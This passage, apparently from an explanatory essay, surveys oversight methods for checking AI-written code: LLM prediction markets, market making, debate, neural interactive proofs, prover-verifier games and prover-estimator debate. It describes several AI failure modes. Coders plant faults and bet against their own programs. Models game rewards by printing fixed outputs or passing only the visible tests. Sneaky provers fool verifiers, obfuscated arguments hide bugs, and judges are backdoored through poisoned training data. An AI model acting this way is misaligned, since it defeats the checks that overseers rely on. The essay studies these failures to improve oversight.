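*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports on markets that used the logarithmic rule on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These markets didn't involve code either. Markets of ten copies of one 8-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%).

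The copies made the same mistakes, as programs by different coders often do. The correlation ρ between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. By a common formula, N correlated forecasters are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies are worth about 1.4. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 1.43. Markets with 40 copies did no better than markets with five. Between different model families the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones.

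Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. These figures may overstate the problem, because the questions target misconceptions that many models learned from the same texts. A market on programs might show less correlation, though the shared geometry mistake in the missile-interceptor experiment suggests that some would remain.

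No published system appears to train code generators through betting, although a small or recent one could easily have escaped notice. Developers instead base rewards on tests. Li and colleagues, for example, also used tests from their trained tester to reward a code generator, without any betting.

### Market making as a training method

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training a model by having an adversary shift its predictions. The model predicts what a human will conclude about a question after hearing the relevant arguments. The question could be whether a program meets its specification.

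1. M states the probability that the human will finally accept that the program is correct.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to change M's prediction as much as possible.
3. M reads the argument and predicts again. The two repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
4. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, which M learns to predict.

Suppose M initially puts the probability that the faulty sorting program is correct at 0.8. The adversary shows that the program returns 5 on `[5, 5, 3]`, and M lowers its estimate to 0.02. Over many rounds, M should learn to start with a low estimate whenever a good counterexample exists, because the adversary will find it. Developers then discard the adversary and use M alone.

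The adversary's reward for each argument is roughly the distance the prediction moves, in this case 0.78. The adversary must be "myopic", meaning it tries to maximise only the reward for its current argument. An adversary that plans ahead could first raise the prediction to 0.95 with a list of passed tests and then reveal the counterexample, for a total reward of 0.15 + 0.93 = 1.08.

A reward for changing an estimate can also encourage half-truths. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), which extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts, gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, and a second brings it back down to 20%. A seller who knows both facts, and whose pay depends on how valuable the information looks at the time, earns more by leaving out the second. A tester could do the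 same by reporting that a program crashes on `[4, 4]` without mentioning that the specification excludes that input. Market making partly defends against this because the adversary can earn a reward in its next turn by supplying the missing fact. M should eventually learn to expect this and stop changing its prediction in response to the half-truth.

The proposal trains M to predict the human's settled opinion, which may be wrong. If the human cannot follow the argument that exposes a bug, M learns to predict the human's mistaken approval. The prediction may also never settle if there is always another argument that would change the human's mind.

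Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version by prompting models, without training them or involving a human. One copy of a model gave a probability, another argued against it, and they continued for up to ten judgements. The five test sets covered truthfulness, ethics and common sense, but not code. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points over the model's first answer in the Qwen family, while results in the GPT and Llama families ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Some of the gain may come from reconsidering an answer several times. The researchers also assumed that both copies acted in good faith, so the experiment provides little evidence about an adversary that has learned to mislead.

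### Planting a fault and betting on it

Hubinger explains the proposal through a trader who can influence the event being bet on. Suppose a pass share costs p and the trader can set the true chance of a pass to q. When q is above p, the trader buys pass shares and earns an average of (q − p)/p per coin. When q is below p, the trader buys fail shares and earns an average of (p − q)/(1 − p) per coin. Either way, the profit grows as the trader moves q further from p. In market making, the trader can only offer arguments, but a coder can change the program.

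Suppose a coder has a good record, and market prices imply a 90% chance that its next program will pass. Fail shares then cost about 0.1 coins each. The coder can buy some, hide a fault in the program and collect ten times what it spent. Sabotage becomes more profitable as traders trust the coder more, because fail shares get cheaper.

A strictly proper score doesn't stop a coder from breaking its own program on purpose, because it rewards honest reports whether or not the program works. A coder with a 70% chance of success earns 0.79 on average for reporting that chance honestly. If it breaks the program and honestly reports a 0% chance, it earns 1. It could also earn 1 by making the program certain to pass and reporting 100%, but that is much harder.

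One remedy is to add a reward B for passing. The honest coder's average becomes qB + 1 − q(1 − q), which is more than the saboteur's 1 whenever B is greater than 1 − q. A reward of 1 is enough for any program with some chance of passing. A fixed reward works here because the score has an upper limit. In a market, a coder can buy many shares, so the designer would have to cap its purchases or forbid it to bet against its own work. Such a ban fails if another agent can place the bet and share the profit, perhaps after spotting a prearranged comment in the code. None of the betting experiments described here let an agent profit by failing on purpose, so they provide no evidence of how often models would try.

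### Choosing easy bets

Under the quadratic score, an honest agent averages 0.99 on a program it is 99% sure about and 0.75 on one it thinks is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it can choose its bets, it will choose programs that are obviously right or obviously wrong and avoid the doubtful cases, where an estimate would be most useful. Assigning the programs at random prevents this. WALLA's baseline also helps, since an agent gains no score for certainty that all the others share.

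A coder can make its own bets easy by writing programs that obviously fail. *Agnostics* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model exploited a similar payoff. The model earned 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. It learned to collect the 0.2, often by writing a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as "0". With a quadratic score and no reward for passing, the same program would earn the maximum, as long as the coder predicted that it would fail.

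### Controlling what resolves the bet

Agents bet on test results, so a market can predict those results accurately and still mislead people about whether the program is correct. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven of the ten training runs in one set ended with a model whose programs passed at least 90% of the visible tests but only 1.7% of all the tests. If the visible tests resolved the bets, a well-informed agent would buy pass shares in these programs. The high price would be an accurate forecast of the visible test results, even though the code hardly ever worked.

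Hidden tests make the market harder to manipulate, but somebody has to write them. Testers already have an incentive to write impossible tests, and a tester that holds fail shares and can add a test would also make a trading profit by doing so. A coder that holds pass shares would gain by getting difficult tests removed. The people or systems that supply the tests therefore need to have no position in the market and no share in anyone's winnings.

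In market making, the human's final opinion resolves the question, and the adversary's job is to influence that opinion. Hubinger suggests letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect how they produced their arguments. An adversary that exposes an earlier lie moves the prediction and earns a reward, so lying should stop earning rewards if lies are reliably found. This requires tools that can detect deception inside a model and a human who understands what the adversary has exposed.

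## Arguing about a program before a weaker judge

Market making ends with a person reading one adversary's arguments. The earlier *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue opposite sides while a human judge picks the winner. For example, the judge could decide whether a program is "easy to maintain", which no test or proof can settle. The proposal relies on competition between the debaters to make up for what the judge doesn't understand.

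### The rules of debate

1. Both agents see a question, such as whether a program does what the customer wanted.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge names the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

The game is zero-sum, and developers use the verdicts to train each agent to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, they can stop at the second step and take the answer without a debate. Human judges are expensive, so a separate model can learn to predict their verdicts and decide most of the training debates.

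The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the claim holds. In their small experiment, agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that had to name the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the agents could reveal only genuine pixels, unlike debaters who can make false statements about a program.

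### Narrowing to one line

Suppose a coder submits this function as part of a large project. The specification asks for the second-largest distinct number.

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    values = clean(numbers)
    values.sort(reverse=True)
    return values[1]
```

A critic claims that the function returns 5 on `[5, 5, 3]`, where the right answer is 3. The coder replies that `clean` removes duplicates, so the function sorts `[5, 3]` and returns 3. The critic answers that `clean` removes only missing values, and quotes the one line it contains:

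```python
return [n for n in numbers if n is not None]
```

The judge now only has to decide whether this line removes the second 5. The line doesn't, so the critic wins, and the judge never has to read the rest of the project.

Running the function would have been quicker here. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute that is harder to settle with a test. A coder defends a change by citing a library's documentation, and the critic replies that the customer's system uses a different version of the library. A test on the coder's machine could pass and still be misleading, but the judge can settle this by looking up which version the customer has.

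### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The more argument the judge receives, the harder the questions it can settle. The examples in the table assume that every program finishes quickly and that the judge can recognise a correct output.

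| What the judge hears | Example of a question it can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does this program pass this test? | P |
| One statement | Is there a short input on which this program fails? | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Is there a short program that is right on every short input? | Σ₂P |
| A long exchange | Which side wins a game of limited length if both play perfectly? | PSPACE |

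The second row is direct judging, where one agent supplies a counterexample and the judge checks it. The third row is the game between a coder and a tester. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

A short debate can settle the result of a long computation because the debaters follow only one branch of the argument. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a program that runs for a million steps. She states what the computer's memory contains at the end and halfway through. If the final result is wrong, one of the two halves contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states the memory contents at the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out.

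The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Debating models tend to be overconfident, and a judge who can be swayed by a confident tone may make mistakes. The halving argument also needs a program that behaves the same way every time. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real models to settle everything in PSPACE.

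### Questioning an expert about code

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) tested debate and several alternatives on real programming exercises. A strong model, the prover, knows more than the verifier but can't be trusted. The verifier, a weaker model, reads the exercise and a program, hears from one or more provers, and then has to accept or reject the program without running anything.

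| Protocol | Who argues | How they communicate |
|---|---|---|
| `adp` | one prover, for acceptance | one message |
| `mac` | one of two provers | one message |
| `debate` | two provers, on opposite sides | the verifier questions both |
| `nip` | one prover, for acceptance | the verifier asks questions, then decides |
| `mnip` | two provers, both for acceptance, who can't confer | the verifier cross-examines them |

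In theory, a single message from one prover lets the verifier settle questions in NP, while debate and `nip` both reach PSPACE. Two provers that cannot communicate with each other reach an even larger class, because the verifier can compare their answers.

The exercises came from APPS, a collection of Python problems with human-written solutions and tests. For each of 4,877 problems, the researchers took two solutions and had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug in one of them. They kept the altered program if it was valid Python and failed at least one test. Half of these bugs changed seven characters or fewer, counting insertions and deletions.

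GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Both were fine-tuned for eight rounds on selected conversations. The verifier was trained on those in which its decision was right, and each prover on those in which the verifier made the decision the prover argued for. A prover that always argues for acceptance is therefore also trained to defend faulty programs. The tests supplied the true labels during training, so the method needs programs whose correctness someone can already establish, at least until the verifier has been trained.

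Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest improvements in accuracy, around 11%, came from `nip` and `mnip`. The researchers plot the other protocols' smaller gains but don't give exact figures.

They also ran ten conversations for each test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged all ten times. They measured this because a verifier with high average accuracy could still fail every time on one kind of bug, and a prover could learn to exploit that. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and `mnip` did best.

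### Why debate leaned towards rejection

Debate did worse than questioning a single prover, mainly because the verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that a debate over code favors the critic, who needs to point to only one bad line, while the defender has to argue that every line is right. Neither side would have this advantage on a question with two equally supported answers.

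The training method made the verifier's bias toward rejecting programs worse. Suppose the verifier starts by accepting 30% of the correct programs and 5% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 of each, it makes the right decision on 30 correct programs and 95 faulty ones. Since it trains only on its right decisions, 76% of its training examples end in rejection, and it learns to reject even more often.

To correct this, the researchers replaced the verifier's decision with the true label in some conversations and trained on all of those. The share of conversations with replaced decisions fell from 80% to zero during training. Every protocol then had fewer programs that the verifier always misjudged, and debate improved the most. But the lone verifier's average accuracy rose a great deal, while the other protocols' averages changed little. Part of the original 11% advantage therefore came from comparing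 the provers with a poorly trained lone verifier.

Earlier debate experiments, mostly on questions about texts, had similarly mixed results. Hammond and Adam-Day note that a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped the judge more than a single adviser did, but had limited benefit compared with letting the judge decide alone.

### Training a model to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried a related method on school mathematics instead of code. They began with a problem that also affects programs, which was that when they trained a model only to get the right answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

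The researchers then trained a large model in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it had to write correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover, it had to write convincing wrong ones. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones on problems with known answers, and then the prover trained against it.

The reward that worked best compared each solution with others written for the same problem in the same role. A solution that convinced the verifier less than average lost 1 point. If a solution scored 0.6 above average, a helpful prover gained 0.6 points for a right answer and lost 0.6 for a wrong one. The sneaky prover's rewards for these solutions had the opposite signs.

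Over the rounds, the sneaky prover made subtler mistakes and needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people got better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's, although it solved many more problems. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

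The small verifier seems to have been a usable stand-in for a hurried person, but its size mattered. The main experiments used a verifier pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Poorly chosen settings could also explain both failures.

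Solutions that were easier to check were correct less often. A model trained only for correct answers solved about 80% of the mathematics problems, while one trained for checkability solved about 60%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and suggest separating the model's own reasoning from the proof it presents.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution for a small verifier without changing the answer. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover trained to be both correct and convincing was right 22.3% of the time.

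That gap is much wider than OpenAI's. Kim and Lee say this may be because their single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator started from a finished solution. The result shows that separation preserved accuracy, but they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The method would be harder to apply to programs. Checking that a translation keeps the solver's answer is easy when the answer is a number. If the translator rewrites a tangled program as a readable one, somebody has to show that the two are equivalent, and program equivalence is undecidable in general. A judge could approve the readable version without noticing that the original behaves differently on a rare input.

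### What a model judge leaves unchecked

*Code Wars* (Astekin, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the attacker that plants flaws, the defender that looks for them and the judge. When the researchers tried the system on technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later changes harder), detection accuracy on a benchmark rose from 19.73% to 49.66%.

The increase is large, but Astekin and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. Both scores would be below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no test, so how good they are depends on how many kinds of debt the benchmark distinguishes. The benchmark does at least measure progress outside the game, where persuading the judge doesn't affect the score.

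One debate in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, from before training, shows how easily an argument can go unchecked. The program had to output N different numbers such that the medians of all stretches of consecutive numbers averaged between N − 1 and N + 1. For N = 4, the critic offered the list 4, 5, 3, 6, got one of its ten medians wrong, and warned that the average might fall outside the range from 3 to 5. The average is actually 4.45, which meets the requirement. The defender didn't point this out, and the verifier rejected the program. A few lines of code would have shown that this example was no evidence against the program, whatever else may have been wrong with it.

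The code itself can also mislead a judge. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a review of language models as judges of software, describes how an attacker could add misleading comments or rearrange code to hide a weakness, and reports that researchers had hardly studied such attacks on judges of software. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a later review, adds that an attacker could tamper with a judge's training data so that a harmless-looking phrase triggers approval. It recommends training judges on successful attacks, which would make the judge another player in an adversarial game.

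If both debaters overlook the same fault, even an honest and careful judge may approve the program, because the judge sees only what the debaters raise. This is more likely when all three are copies of one model, since copies share many of their mistakes.

Some of these problems disappear if the players have to settle their dispute by running code. In *SwingArena* by Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), one model submits a change to a software project and another reviews it by writing tests. A continuous integration pipeline then automatically builds the changed project and runs the tests. A persuasive argument can't make a failing test pass, but the tests may still be wrong or miss a fault.

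### Arguments too long to refute

The main objection to debate is that a false argument can be too long and complicated for either side to find its flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace it to work by Barnes in 2020, in which such arguments arose unintentionally.

In their clearest example, N is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows that N is not prime, so both debaters know that one of Alice's claims is false. But nobody has a practical way to find the factors of such a number, so Bob can't say which claim it is.

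The same trick can hide a fault in a program. Suppose somebody adds this line to a correct program for the second-largest number:

```python
if numbers[0] > 1 and numbers[1] > 1 and numbers[0] * numbers[1] == N:
    return 0
```

Both debaters can be sure that some input makes the program return the wrong answer, but neither can produce one. Bob could tell the judge about the quick test, but not in a debate that only lets Bob challenge one of Alice's claims. In a real project, the fault could be an ordinary bug in a million lines of code, with the coder's explanation spread over hundreds of plausible claims.

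A false argument whose error Bob can't locate undermines the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell. If Alice splits its argument into ten parts at each stage and Bob has to guess which one is false, Bob's chance of following the error is one in ten after one stage and one in 100,000 after five. Alice can make such an argument without knowing where the error is either.

One earlier remedy was to drop the narrowing and make the coder write out a complete argument that the judge could follow. The coder would then have to document how and why every part of the program works, which gives up the main advantage of debate.

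### Giving doubts a number

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to let Bob express doubt without locating the error. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice claims that the program is correct, and Bob states a probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into smaller ones, and Bob assigns probabilities to them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
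4. They repeat this until the claim is small enough for the judge to check.

If Alice says "too low", Alice's reward is the truth (1 or 0) minus Bob's probability. If Alice says "too high", the sign is reversed. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Nobody knows the truth before the last stage, so until then the rules compare each of Bob's probabilities with those it gives next. Bob therefore loses reward for being inconsistent. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate supports Alice's claim.

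Suppose a program has ten parts and exactly one hides a bug that neither side can find. Bob says that the whole program has no chance of being correct and that each part has a 90% chance. These estimates are consistent, because one part is certain to fail and it could be any of the ten. Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low. On average it earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns zero on average. Alice can win only by knowing something about the parts that Bob's estimates miss, and Alice can't get that knowledge from an obfuscated argument.

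Now suppose that all ten parts work and Alice knows it, but Bob gives the same estimates. Alice earns 0.1 for whichever part it picks, which does little to make up for Bob's complete denial that the program works, so the rules raise the stakes at each stage. An argument has stability ρ if small doubts about its individual claims can cause at most ρ times as much doubt about its conclusion, and the stakes must then grow by a factor of ρ at each stage.

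When all ten parts of a program must work, a 1% doubt about each part can add up to a 10% doubt about the program, so ρ is 10. An argument that rests on the majority of the evidence is more stable. If two thirds of the evidence supports a conclusion, ρ is only 4, however many pieces there are.

With these rules, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins if it has a sufficiently stable argument and knows the truth of each claim. They also prove that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can keep a dishonest prover from gaining by obfuscation, on average over many questions. This second guarantee holds even when the prover's argument is unstable. The 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

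"Comparable" allows for a large difference in practice. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each stage. The factor is 128 for two claims and more than ten billion for ten, so Alice has to split its argument into very few pieces at a time. Low stability adds to Bob's computation. With ρ at 10 and four stages, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/10,000. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough to detect such a small payoff, and the computation needed grows with the square of that accuracy.

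The requirement for stability fits programs poorly, because one bad line can make an otherwise correct program fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the coder could provide many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive. Bob would give low probabilities to parts that looked risky, and the coder would have to answer with more evidence. But overlapping tests are better evidence that a program usually works than that it always does. If the coder can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects the program even if every line is right.
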